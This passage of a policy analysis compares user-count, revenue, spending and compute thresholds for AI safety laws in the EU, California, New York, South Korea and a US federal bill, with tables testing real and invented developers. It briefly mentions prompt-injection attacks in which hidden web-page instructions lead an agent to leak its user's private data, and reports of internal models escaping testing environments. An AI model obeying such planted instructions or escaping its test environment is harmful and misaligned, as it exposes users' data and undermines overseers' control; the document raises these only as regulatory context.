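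A harder problem is that the AI Act regulates models, while people use products. The study would count each model version separately. If a chatbot split its 60 million users evenly between two versions, each version would have only 30 million. The DMA prohibits splitting up a service to stay below its thresholds, and a reach test for models would need a similar rule, especially now that some chatbots choose a model for each request.

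The paper rejects simpler sources of data. Downloads, search traffic and news coverage show how popular a model is, but not how many people in the EU use it in a given month. Surveys wouldn't work well either, because most people don't know which model version is behind the product they use, and the regulator would have to repeat them very often.

### Who would report, and at what number?

Röttger and colleagues suggest two thresholds. A company would start reporting once it had perhaps several thousand users across all its models, a threshold they expect would cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count as a possible source of systemic risk only once the model had millions of users across all the companies that offer it.

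The reporting threshold depends on the number of users rather than revenue or staff because a small company can serve many people. The threshold would also cover private tools, so a bank with a chatbot for 80,000 employees might have to file a monthly report. People who run a model on their own computer for personal use wouldn't be included.

The experts don't propose exact numbers, because nobody has the data to choose them. They expect a few models to have most of the users and many others to have very few. They propose making companies report for several months before the regulator sets the thresholds. The regulator could then choose, for instance, a reporting threshold that covers 90% of all use. It would also have to decide how many requests make someone a user. The experts want the minimum to be more than one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual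 users.

This is a more careful way to set a threshold than the one legislators used for the DMA, where they had to rely mostly on public data. However, Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. Many of the companies involved only offer access to somebody else's model, and the rules for model providers probably don't cover all of them.

### Are the risks of reach the same as the risks of capability?

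The study by Röttger and colleagues, which is mainly about bias, gives a reason to consider a model's number of users separately from its capability. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one political side has little effect on any one person, but if tens of millions of people use it, the small effects could together shift public opinion. They give similar examples for gender stereotypes, American cultural norms and false claims about climate change. Any reasonably capable model can have these faults, so a model doesn't need to be near the frontier to cause this kind of harm.

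They think the risks of reach are more likely but less severe than those of frontier capability, and they don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. People already use these models on a huge scale, so harm from bias is "almost certainly" happening now. Helping somebody make a biological weapon could be catastrophic, but experts disagree about how likely a model is to do that.

The comparison is based on argument, and the study doesn't estimate how far any chatbot has changed what people believe. It also leaves out models in hospitals, banks and power grids, where a fault could do serious damage even with few direct users. Reach and capability can also combine. If a very capable model has a security flaw that lets attackers take control of it, the damage depends partly on how many people have given it access to their email and files.

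Still, the distinction affects what a regulator would require after designating a model. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the code of practice, which describes how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The draft's four main types of systemic risk all came from frontier capabilities. Providers could add tests for political or racial bias to their risk reports, but the duty to protect a model against theft would do little to reduce bias in a homework helper.

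The authors therefore don't conclude that the Commission should use reach. They warn that doing so would subject more companies to the rules, could distract from the most dangerous models, and would require regulators to be experts in social effects as well as security. A rule about bias could also be politically contentious.

### When does size add companies, and when does it exempt them?

A size test can widen or narrow a law's coverage, depending on how legislators combine it with a compute test. If a model qualifies through either compute or reach, as in the November 2023 draft, the size test adds models that the compute test would miss. If a developer must meet both a compute and a revenue threshold, the revenue test exempts some developers that meet the compute threshold. A law can also use size alone for a duty that has little to do with capability.

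| Law or bill | Size test | Effect of the size test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users, and the number of end users | Helps the Commission add models below the compute threshold |
| California's SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million | Exempts smaller frontier developers from the heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Revenue of $500 million | Exempts smaller frontier developers from the heavier duties |
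| US FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 version) | Revenue and spending on AI development | Exempts smaller frontier developers from the two higher tiers |
| California's AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million monthly users | Adds popular services, whatever their training compute |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Revenue or daily users | Adds a duty for large foreign companies |

The DMA uses size to find companies that need more rules, but the American frontier laws use it for nearly the opposite purpose. California, New York and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act start with a model's compute, then use size to spare smaller developers.

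### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the law's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must still publish basic information about new frontier models and report serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and assess the risks of using their models internally.

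A company that uses a dangerous model only internally can therefore avoid the most relevant duty if its revenue is low enough. The test also lags behind growth. A developer that earned $300 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 wouldn't count as large until January 2029.

The revenue figure in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. As in the DMA, a small laboratory inside a large group counts as large. But the revenue of a minority investor without control doesn't count, even if that investor pays for most of the laboratory's computing.

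According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department sends legislators an annual report with recommendations. California therefore has no equivalent of qualitative designation, so legislators have to pass an amendment if the thresholds miss an important developer.

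New York replaced the RAISE Act's compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any after that. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

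The change reduced the number of developers with the heavier duties. A developer that has spent heavily on computing but sold very little could have counted as large under a compute-based test, but doesn't under a revenue test. Matching California does simplify the rules for companies that operate in both states, as nearly all do.

Neither state's law covers businesses that only use other companies' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company isn't a frontier developer in New York if it only builds applications on someone else's model or hosts it. Such a company could have 100 million users and billions in revenue and still have no duties under the RAISE Act, but smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model.

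### Revenue and spending in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, has a more elaborate size test. As Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes it, the bill starts with the same 10^26 operations as the state laws, but officials could adjust the thresholds by rule. It then divides frontier developers by size. A summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026) gives the figures for the two higher tiers:

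| Tier | Revenue | AI-related development spending | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report safety incidents |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire licensed outside auditors |

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from Lori Trahan's office, defines the spending to include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. A developer therefore can't lower the total by recording a training run as a long-term investment. A slight drawback is that spending on safety tests also moves a company towards the next tier, though it is unlikely to be a large share of $1 billion.

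Spending is probably a better guide to capability than revenue. It shows how much effort a company puts into building models, while its revenue could come mostly from advertising or phones. The federal and state tests can therefore give different results for the same developer. Suppose two developers have each trained a model above 10^26 operations:

- One has revenue of $600 million and spends $800 million on AI development. It is large in California but not under the federal bill.
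- The other has revenue of $60 million and spends $2 billion. It is large under the federal bill but not in California.

A laboratory with no revenue wouldn't count as large under either, even if investors had given it $5 billion to spend. The federal bill's $50 million revenue requirement therefore seems hard to justify, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford to write a safety plan, whether or not it has customers.

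As in California, the audit requirement became narrower during drafting. A June FAQ from Lori Trahan's office (2026) described an earlier plan that would have required every large frontier developer to hire outside auditors. The July bill requires only very large frontier developers to do so.

These details may change again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. It also described two serious competitors, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally.

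User counts couldn't select new models for that kind of testing, but a test based on the company's revenue or spending could.

### User counts for labels and local representatives

Some AI laws about ordinary use already rely on user counts. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must offer a free tool for detecting content the system has made, and must include information in its images, video and audio that identifies them as AI-generated. Training compute is irrelevant here because a fairly simple image generator can put a large number of convincing fakes online if enough people use it.

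In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a user threshold for another risk that arises from ordinary use. Its draft rules for AI companions and other services that imitate human personalities would have required a security assessment at 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Those thresholds are low for a country of 1.4 billion people, and a moderately successful app would reach them long before it came close to the reach that the DSA requires.

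South Korea keeps size and capability apart within a single law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses 10^26 operations as a threshold for duties to manage the risks of advanced systems. Size determines which foreign AI companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative. A company needs one if it meets any of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
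- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million)
- an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

A local representative gives the Korean authorities someone to contact and hold responsible, but doesn't make a model safer. A representative is most useful when a foreign company has many Korean customers, so revenue and user numbers are fairly good tests for this duty. The threshold for AI revenue is low, so a specialist AI company can qualify with a small fraction of the total revenue that a general technology company would need.

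## Which AI developers would each test catch?

The table below applies four tests to five real AI developers and three invented ones. It borrows the platform laws' numbers without their definitions, so a "yes" doesn't mean that a company is legally a gatekeeper or belongs in the DSA's top tier. The tests are:

- **DMA figures:** €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, plus 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Only the latest figures count here, although the real law looks back three years for turnover and users.
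- **DSA figure:** 45 million monthly EU users, for any kind of AI product.
- **EU compute test:** a model trained with more than 10^25 operations.
- **State-law test:** a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, as in California and New York.

The invented developers are:

- Tarnbeck, a laboratory that investors value at $100 billion. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, uses it only internally and has no revenue.
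- Pinnock, a firm with 40 staff. It found a very efficient training method, and its model matches the best in the world after only 6 × 10^24 operations.
- Chatterby, a companion app that rents its model from another company and has never trained one.

| Developer | Revenue | Valuation | Monthly EU users | Largest training run | DMA figures | DSA figure | EU compute test | State-law test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
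| OpenAI | $10 billion (Q3 2026) | $1.25 trillion (Nov 2026) | 185.6 million, search only (Apr–Sept 2026) | Assumed above 10^26 | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Anthropic | $17 billion (Q3 2026) | $1.5 trillion (Nov 2026) | "Well below" 45 million (May–Oct 2025) | Assumed above 10^26 | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Google | Far above the thresholds | Far above the threshold | 364 million, Google Search (Aug 2026) | Assumed above 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
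| Mistral | Can't change the result | Can't change the result | Below 45 million (June 2026) | Assumed 10^25 to 10^26 | No | No | Probably | No |
| Moonshot AI | Can't change the result | Can't change the result | Assumed below 45 million | Assumed 10^25 to 10^26 | No | No | Probably | No |
| Tarnbeck (invented) | None | $100 billion | None | 3 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pinnock (invented) | $20 million | $600 million | 200,000 | 6 × 10^24 | No | No | No | No |
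| Chatterby (invented) | $900 million | $12 billion | 70 million | None | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Total** | | | | | **2** | **3** | **6** | **3** |

"Probably" marks a result that depends on an assumption and is counted as a yes in the totals. Without these results, the totals would be one, three, four and zero.

None of the four tests catches Pinnock. (The real AI Act would still require it to report its model, because that duty depends on capability.)

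### The figures for the real developers

OpenAI's quarterly revenue almost tripled in a year, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The valuation comes from a funding round reported the same month in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

OpenAI's user figure covers only ChatGPT search but is still far above 45 million. OpenAI's result under the DMA figures is given as "probably" because it hasn't published a count of EU business users. If the test required three years of user numbers, as the real DMA does, it would catch only Google, not OpenAI.

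OpenAI passes the DMA's financial test much more easily on market value than on turnover. Its valuation is more than ten times the market-value threshold. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so a little under a fifth of that would have to come from the EU to reach the €7.5 billion turnover threshold.

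Anthropic is just as rich but has far fewer EU users. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives its revenue, and *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (ABC15, 2026) gives its value when it listed on the stock market. Anthropic says only that it had "well below" 45 million EU users in the six months to October 2025.

That statement is over a year old, and the company has been growing fast. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile that draws on the listing documents, shows revenue of $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It also mentions about 40 million smaller customers worldwide. That is fewer than 45 million even if all of them lived in the EU, though the customer count seems to cover only paying people and businesses.

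A user count probably understates how many people rely on Anthropic's model, Claude, because Anthropic is unlikely to count people who use products that other businesses build on it. About 47% of the company's 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026).

Anthropic also shows how quickly a company can pass a market-value test. Sacra puts its valuation at $61.5 billion in March 2025, below the DMA's €75 billion threshold (then roughly $80 billion), and at $183 billion that September. Its EU turnover was far below the DMA's turnover threshold. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, so the EU can't have contributed more than about $1.5 billion.

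Google's parent, Alphabet, has been a gatekeeper since 2023, and its exact revenue and market value don't matter here. The 364 million users reported by PPC Land (2026) are users of Google Search. Google's chatbot, Gemini, would probably pass the DSA threshold on its own. It had more than 1 billion monthly users worldwide in August 2026, according to Sacra. It would pass if 4.5% of them were in the EU, which has over 5% of the world's population.

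Mistral AI's *How does Mistral comply with the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)?* puts the French developer's EU users below 45 million, without giving a number. Mistral therefore doesn't meet the DMA's size thresholds, whatever its revenue or market value. Moonshot, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models, doesn't meet them either if it has fewer than 45 million EU users.

The compute column is the least reliable. It assumes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, but Kaplan's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models leaves open whether Anthropic has.

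Moonshot's compute needs a rough calculation. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If 4% are active for each token and Moonshot trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (both guesses), the total is:

6 × (1.12 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^25

If 2% of the parameters were active, the total would be half that, and Moonshot would fall below the threshold in the EU compute test. Reaching 10^26 with the same number of tokens would require about 40% to be active, an unusually high share for a model of this kind.

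Mistral's place between 10^25 and 10^26 is an assumption, though the company could probably have afforded a run at the bottom of that range.

### Combining compute with user numbers

Legislators could combine a compute test with a user test in several ways. Suppose a law imposes both model duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting the model against theft, and public-impact duties, such as assessing the product's effects on minors and giving researchers access to data.

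The EU compute test covers six of the eight developers and the DSA figure covers three, with OpenAI and Google on both lists. If meeting either trigger is enough, the law covers seven developers. If a developer must meet both, the law covers only OpenAI and Google. If the law keeps separate lists, a developer has only the duties attached to each trigger it meets.

| Combination | Developers covered | Added to the compute test | Lost from the compute test | Sets of duties imposed |
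|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either trigger, all duties | 7 | Chatterby | None | 14 |
| Both triggers, all duties | 2 | None | Anthropic, Mistral, Moonshot, Tarnbeck | 4 |
| Separate lists | 7 | Chatterby, for public-impact duties only | None | 9 |

The "either" rule and separate lists cover the same seven developers, but the "either" rule imposes five more sets of duties. Four are public-impact duties for Anthropic, Mistral, Moonshot and Tarnbeck, although Tarnbeck has no public users to study. The fifth set is model duties for Chatterby, which would have to protect a model it doesn't own and may not have a copy of.

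Requiring both triggers imposes five fewer sets than separate lists. The same four developers lose their model duties, and Chatterby loses its public-impact duties.

The overlap between the lists determines how much the choice matters. If every popular product came from a company with a large model of its own, the "either" rule would add nobody to the compute test. This happens if legislators use the DMA figures instead of the DSA figure. Only OpenAI and Google pass the DMA figures, and both also pass the compute test, so the "either" total is 6 + 2 − 2 = 6 and the "both" total stays at two.

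The state-law test already requires developers to meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Without the revenue threshold, it would cover four developers instead of three, adding Tarnbeck. If meeting either threshold were enough, it would cover at least five, because Chatterby's revenue is above $500 million. It would also cover Mistral and Moonshot if their revenues were above that level. Unless the law first specified which kinds of company it applied to, it would even cover high-revenue companies outside AI, such as a supermarket chain.

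These counts also depend on which developer a user is counted toward. Suppose Chatterby rents its model from Mistral, and a regulator adds up a model's users across different companies' products, as Röttger and colleagues suggest. Mistral would then have at least 70 million EU users and pass the DSA threshold. The user list would grow from three to four and the "both" list from two to three, but the "either" total would still be seven because Mistral already passes the compute test.

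Something similar could happen with real products. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra. Anyone can download Moonshot's models, so Moonshot may have no way of knowing how many people use products built on them.

### What happens if the compute threshold moves?

The next table keeps the user threshold at 45 million and changes only the compute threshold.

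| Compute threshold | Compute alone | Either trigger | Both triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| 10^25 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 10^26 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10^26, if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all below it | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Halving the EU's threshold adds Pinnock, and the "either" rule then covers all eight developers. Raising it tenfold removes Mistral and Moonshot. The "both" total doesn't change in the first three rows, because only three developers have enough users and one of them, Chatterby, has no model of its own.

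The last row uses the same threshold as the row above but a different guess about the three largest laboratories. The compute test would then cover only Tarnbeck, the "both" rule would cover nobody, and the state-law test would cover no developers instead of three. At a threshold of 10^26, what outsiders don't know about training runs matters as much as a tenfold change in the threshold.

Legislators could raise the DSA's user threshold from 45 million to 65 million without changing any result in the main table. At 75 million, Chatterby would drop out. But nobody outside the companies can calculate the effect of lowering it to, say, 20 million, because Anthropic and Mistral don't give exact user numbers. If each had 25 million users, the "both" total would double to four.

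The date of the figures can matter more than the threshold. ChatGPT search was just below the user threshold in March 2025, so the "both" rule would have missed OpenAI then but covered it six months later.

Some services on the actual DSA list are very close to the threshold. PPC Land notes that XNXX is listed at exactly 45 million users and Roblox at 46.6 million, so a threshold 5% higher would exclude at least those two. The Commission publishes these numbers without endorsing the methods companies used to calculate them, and an error of a few per cent could also move a service across the threshold.

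The $500 million revenue threshold could be raised much further, to $4.5 billion, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all still meet it on their 2025 revenue. At $5 billion, the revenue figure for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, Anthropic would fall short by about 8%. It would meet that threshold from January 2027, when the test would start using 2026 revenue, because its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than $15 billion.

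## Would market-power tests put safety duties on the right companies?

Most people who want AI safety law to select companies instead of models propose tests only loosely related to market power, such as research spending or the number of people a company's models affect. A regulator could apply those tests without asking whether customers could switch to another supplier.

In December 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre for foundation models, published a compromise proposal by Rishi Bommasani and four co-authors. They wanted to put a model in a stricter tier once it had demonstrated a significant impact on society. Their possible measures included:

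- the number of paying customers
- the number of applications built on the model, and the total number of people using them
- how many of the AI Act's high-risk areas those applications cover
- the number of queries the model receives

They left the threshold to the EU's AI Office, which could have changed it quickly. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that legislators instead chose compute as the default criterion.

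*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes a trigger based on the company. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper offers the figure only as an illustration.

### The case for putting duties on large companies

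One argument for market-power tests is that large companies can afford the duties. The Stanford CRFM group could not estimate the cost of its upper-tier duties, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building and running a high-impact model. This supports a spending test better than a user test, because a free chatbot can have 50 million users and still lose money.

Size tests also spare smaller rivals from safety duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that these tests save regulators' scarce time, because only five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

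However, *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that compute thresholds also spare small companies. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, written during the AI Act debate, proposed tiers based on how general a model's capabilities are, with compute as a temporary stand-in. It counted about ten providers in its top tier, compared with more than 400 providers of generative AI.

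As computing gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed compute threshold, so the exemption it provides shrinks. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed such a threshold by the end of 2028. Cheaper computing doesn't push a company over a spending threshold in the same way, but this also means a spending test can miss a company that reaches the frontier cheaply.

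The argument from reach is that a widely used model can do a lot of harm without being the most capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks in which someone hides instructions on a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page then reveals its user's private information. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses use the same system, one such weakness could cause failures across the economy. (Röttger and colleagues made a similar point about small political biases.)

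Stanford CRFM's measures would detect this kind of exposure better than the platform laws' user counts. Counting high-risk areas, for example, would partly address Google's objection about models with few users in critical sectors. To collect the data, the group suggested that application developers declare which models they depend on. Those declarations wouldn't cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

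Market power matters to the part of the argument about whether customers can make a model provider fix a fault. The Stanford group observed that model providers often have enough bargaining power to dictate contracts. Suppose a small company sells software for hospitals, and the model behind it sometimes invents drug doses. The company can't retrain the model, may not be able to inspect it, and might need a year to switch to another. The duty to fix the fault belongs with the provider, and its customers are less able to force a repair when switching is harder. A test for gatekeeping would be useful here, though the provider should probably have to fix such a fault even if its customers could easily leave.

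### Is a company easier to define than a model?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue mainly that companies change more slowly than models. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in September 2024 that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

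Compute thresholds once helped identify the companies building the largest models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling up pre-training took so many chips and so much energy that regulators could see which companies were doing it. That signal has weakened as developers have come to rely more on later stages of training.

The definition of training compute also leaves awkward questions for a legislature. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for instance:

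- If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model goes on learning after release, does all the compute used to run it become training compute?
- If a model above the threshold discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a model below the threshold, does the law cover the new model?

American states could answer these questions differently, so a model might be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

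A company-level rule can work without defining what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems. Between those dates, it would also report major decisions, such as releasing a model, connecting it to new tools or changing its training.

Some risks come from a company's practices or its combination of models rather than from any single model. A company could fail to protect a valuable training method, or hire somebody who sabotages its security. It might have one model that is good at acting independently but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Together they could cause concern even if neither would cause much alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures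 can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug usually doesn't change that way after it leaves the factory.

Their trigger also has a definition problem. It covers spending on models meant to match or exceed typical human reasoning across many kinds of task. A company could say its models have a narrower purpose, or that it bought its chips to serve customers and not for research. Accountants could probably settle the chip question, but a dispute about purpose might be harder to resolve than one about the number of operations.

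A company could also divide its research among several subsidiaries to evade the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies could credibly claim to be at the frontier.

A company-level approach could use an industry body as well as a government regulator. According to an article in Lawfare, the US executive branch was considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would have the force of law. Critics worry that the industry would control it or that its rules would be stifling. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, so somebody would still have to define a frontier developer.

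### Small developers, internal models and slow tests

The most serious objection to user and revenue tests is that a dangerous model may have neither users nor revenue. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions recent incidents in which models in internal use at companies escaped their testing environments. A company could also use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. In both cases, a law with a threshold of 45 million users would apply too late or never.

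A spending test deals with much of this problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version includes planned spending, so it can apply before a company trains or releases a model. It would cover Tarnbeck, the invented laboratory with no customers, if Tarnbeck spent more than $1 billion a year on research. But it wouldn't cover Pinnock, the invented firm whose 40 staff built a leading model cheaply.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a world with many Pinnocks would need other measures, and say they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. If only a few such developers had dangerous models, a separate company-level law might work. If many did, governments might consider restricting who could possess powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan think large investments in protecting critical infrastructure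 would then be justified.

They still expect the most advanced companies to need their own rules. That is reasonable if dangerous capabilities appear first at large developers and take years to spread. If small developers catch up within months, the law gives everyone else little time to prepare.

Tests based on several years of user numbers are also too slow for chatbots, which can gain tens of millions of users in six months. Supporters of size tests can reply that legislators don't have to copy the DMA's three-year rule, and that a test of planned spending wouldn't require past data.

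The three-year rule makes sense in competition law because a company that is large one year may lose its customers the next. But a security flaw can harm people in a product's first month, so a safety law does not need the DMA's requirement of an entrenched position.

Another objection is that putting a company on a list for safety duties doesn't reduce its market power. A developer could publish a thorough risk assessment every year and still raise its prices, favour its own products and cut off a customer that had become a rival. It might even gain business if customers saw official supervision as a sign of quality.

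Safety law can be worth having even if it doesn't reduce companies' power, which takes different duties. It can avoid adding to concentration by exempting smaller companies, and its reports might give competition authorities useful evidence.

### Safety duties and gatekeeper duties

Yasar and colleagues looked at which gatekeeper duties would suit AI developers. One would stop a developer from using the data of businesses that build on its model to compete with them. Others would stop it from forcing those businesses to use its payment or identification services, or from making people sign up for a second major service to use the first. They cite reports that Microsoft threatened to cut off at least two customers that had used its search data to build their own AI tools. A rule against that would help the customers, but nobody would learn from it whether Microsoft's models were safe.

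The Stanford CRFM group's proposed upper tier would have imposed quite different duties. Providers would have had to test their models by attacking them, give outside auditors access, protect the models against theft and report harmful incidents.

| Duty | Main purpose | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperability | Let rivals' products work with the gatekeeper's | Mixed: more choice, but more software with access to sensitive functions |
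| Data access | Help users switch and rivals improve | Mixed: outside researchers may learn more, but sensitive data spreads |
| No self-preferencing | Give rivals' services fair treatment | Usually small |
| Risk assessment | Find possible harm before it happens | Direct, if the company acts on the results |
| Security | Prevent theft and tampering | Direct |
| Incident reports | Help regulators and other developers learn from failures | Direct, but only after something has gone wrong |

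Legislators can choose a different test for each duty. They could use research spending to decide which companies must protect models against theft, and the DMA's criteria to decide which must let customers take their data elsewhere. If one list determined both, a laboratory might be required to offer fair terms even though it has no customers, and a dominant app store might be subject to model-security rules without having a model.

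### When does opening access conflict with restricting it?

Many gatekeeper duties don't conflict with safety. A developer can let people export their conversations, or stop requiring a second subscription, without making its model more dangerous. Conflicts arise when a competition rule requires access that a safety rule, or a cautious developer, would limit.

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and offers it first to 50 banks and security companies so they can repair their systems. A small security company left off the list loses business to competitors on it, and from its position a restriction made for safety looks much like one made for profit. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants the DMA's duties updated to deal with restrictions on access to models and discriminatory terms for developers who connect to them.

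The developer's treatment of its own business would be good evidence of its motive. If it sells a security product that uses the model but refuses to supply the model to competitors, its safety explanation is less convincing. A regulator could require it to publish its conditions for access and apply them equally to everyone, including its own product teams. The developer could still turn away a customer that couldn't keep the model secure.

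The European Commission already faces a similar question in its proceeding on outside AI services' access to Android. An assistant is more useful if it can read messages and open other apps, but somebody who tricks it can then do more damage. Gatekeepers told the Commission that interoperability can harm security and privacy. They also benefit from keeping rivals out, so a regulator can't simply accept their judgement.

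The DMA's rule on outside apps and app stores offers a partial solution. Gatekeepers may take measures to protect security or comply with other laws, provided those measures are strictly necessary and proportionate. This works well for an app that might damage a phone. It is less clear how a similar rule for AI models would apply to a developer that refused access because a customer might use the model to attack a power grid. The developer could point to the AI Act if that law required the restriction, but its case would probably be weaker if the restriction came only from its voluntary safety policy.

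Data sharing conflicts with privacy. Rival search engines say the way Google anonymizes its search data removes too much useful information, but a weaker method might let someone identify the people who searched. The Commission and the EU's data protection authorities are writing joint guidelines on how the DMA and privacy law interact. Similar guidelines for the DMA and the AI Act would help AI developers, especially if they made clear who decides whether a safety restriction is necessary.

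A developer can largely avoid a conflict between monitoring for misuse and complying with the DMA. It may need to look at its customers' requests to find out whether someone is planning a cyberattack. The DMA bans gatekeepers from using business customers' data to compete with them, and using the data to catch attackers isn't competing. The developer would mainly have to keep what its safety staff see away from its product teams.

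### Has the DMA made markets less concentrated?

Two years after the DMA's main duties began to apply, the European Commission had evidence that gatekeepers had changed their behaviour and that some smaller companies had benefited:

- **Browsers:** Apple and Google began asking people which browser and search engine they wanted. Aloha, a small browser, reported a 250% jump in new users, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France.
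- **App stores:** At least five outside app stores began distributing apps on Apple's devices. Epic Games reported that the share of people who gave up while installing its store fell from 65% to 25% after Apple simplified the process. Of every 100 people who started, 75 therefore finished instead of 35.
- **Messaging:** Two new services, BirdyChat and Haiket, started working with WhatsApp in November 2025.
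- **Personal data:** At some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refused to let the company combine their data across services.
- **Moving data:** About 40 outside developers, many of them small companies, had connected to gatekeepers' systems for transferring people's data, according to the European Commission's summary of its review.

These figures don't measure market share. A browser whose new users rose from 1,000 to 3,500 a month would also show a 250% increase, but this might have little effect on Apple's Safari. Several of the figures come from companies that want the law to succeed. The Commission said it was too early to judge many of the effects and planned its next review for 2029.

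Other duties had produced little. Rival search engines were interested in Google's search data, but there was "no meaningful uptake" of the dataset. Apple received 102 requests for interoperability between May and December 2025, and its 2026 compliance report listed 22 requests that had led to a solution. Google had received 57 public requests by March 2026 but hadn't released a solution for any of them. Some of those requests may have been unreasonable or too recent to answer, but a legal right to access can still be slow to produce a working product.

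Some businesses said the law had harmed them. Google changed its search page to give more room to services such as travel and price comparison sites. One trade association blamed these changes for a 40–50% loss of unpaid search traffic at some retailers, and small hotels and other hospitality businesses reported 20–30% drops in web traffic or direct sales. These groups have an interest in the outcome, and AI answers in search results may have reduced traffic over the same period. Still, some of the sites that gained prominence belong to other gatekeepers, so the changes may have partly moved business from one powerful company to another.

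Consumers may also have to wait longer for new products. Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) reports that Apple's delay of AI features for Siri turned the law into a consumer issue, and questions the law's measurable benefits.

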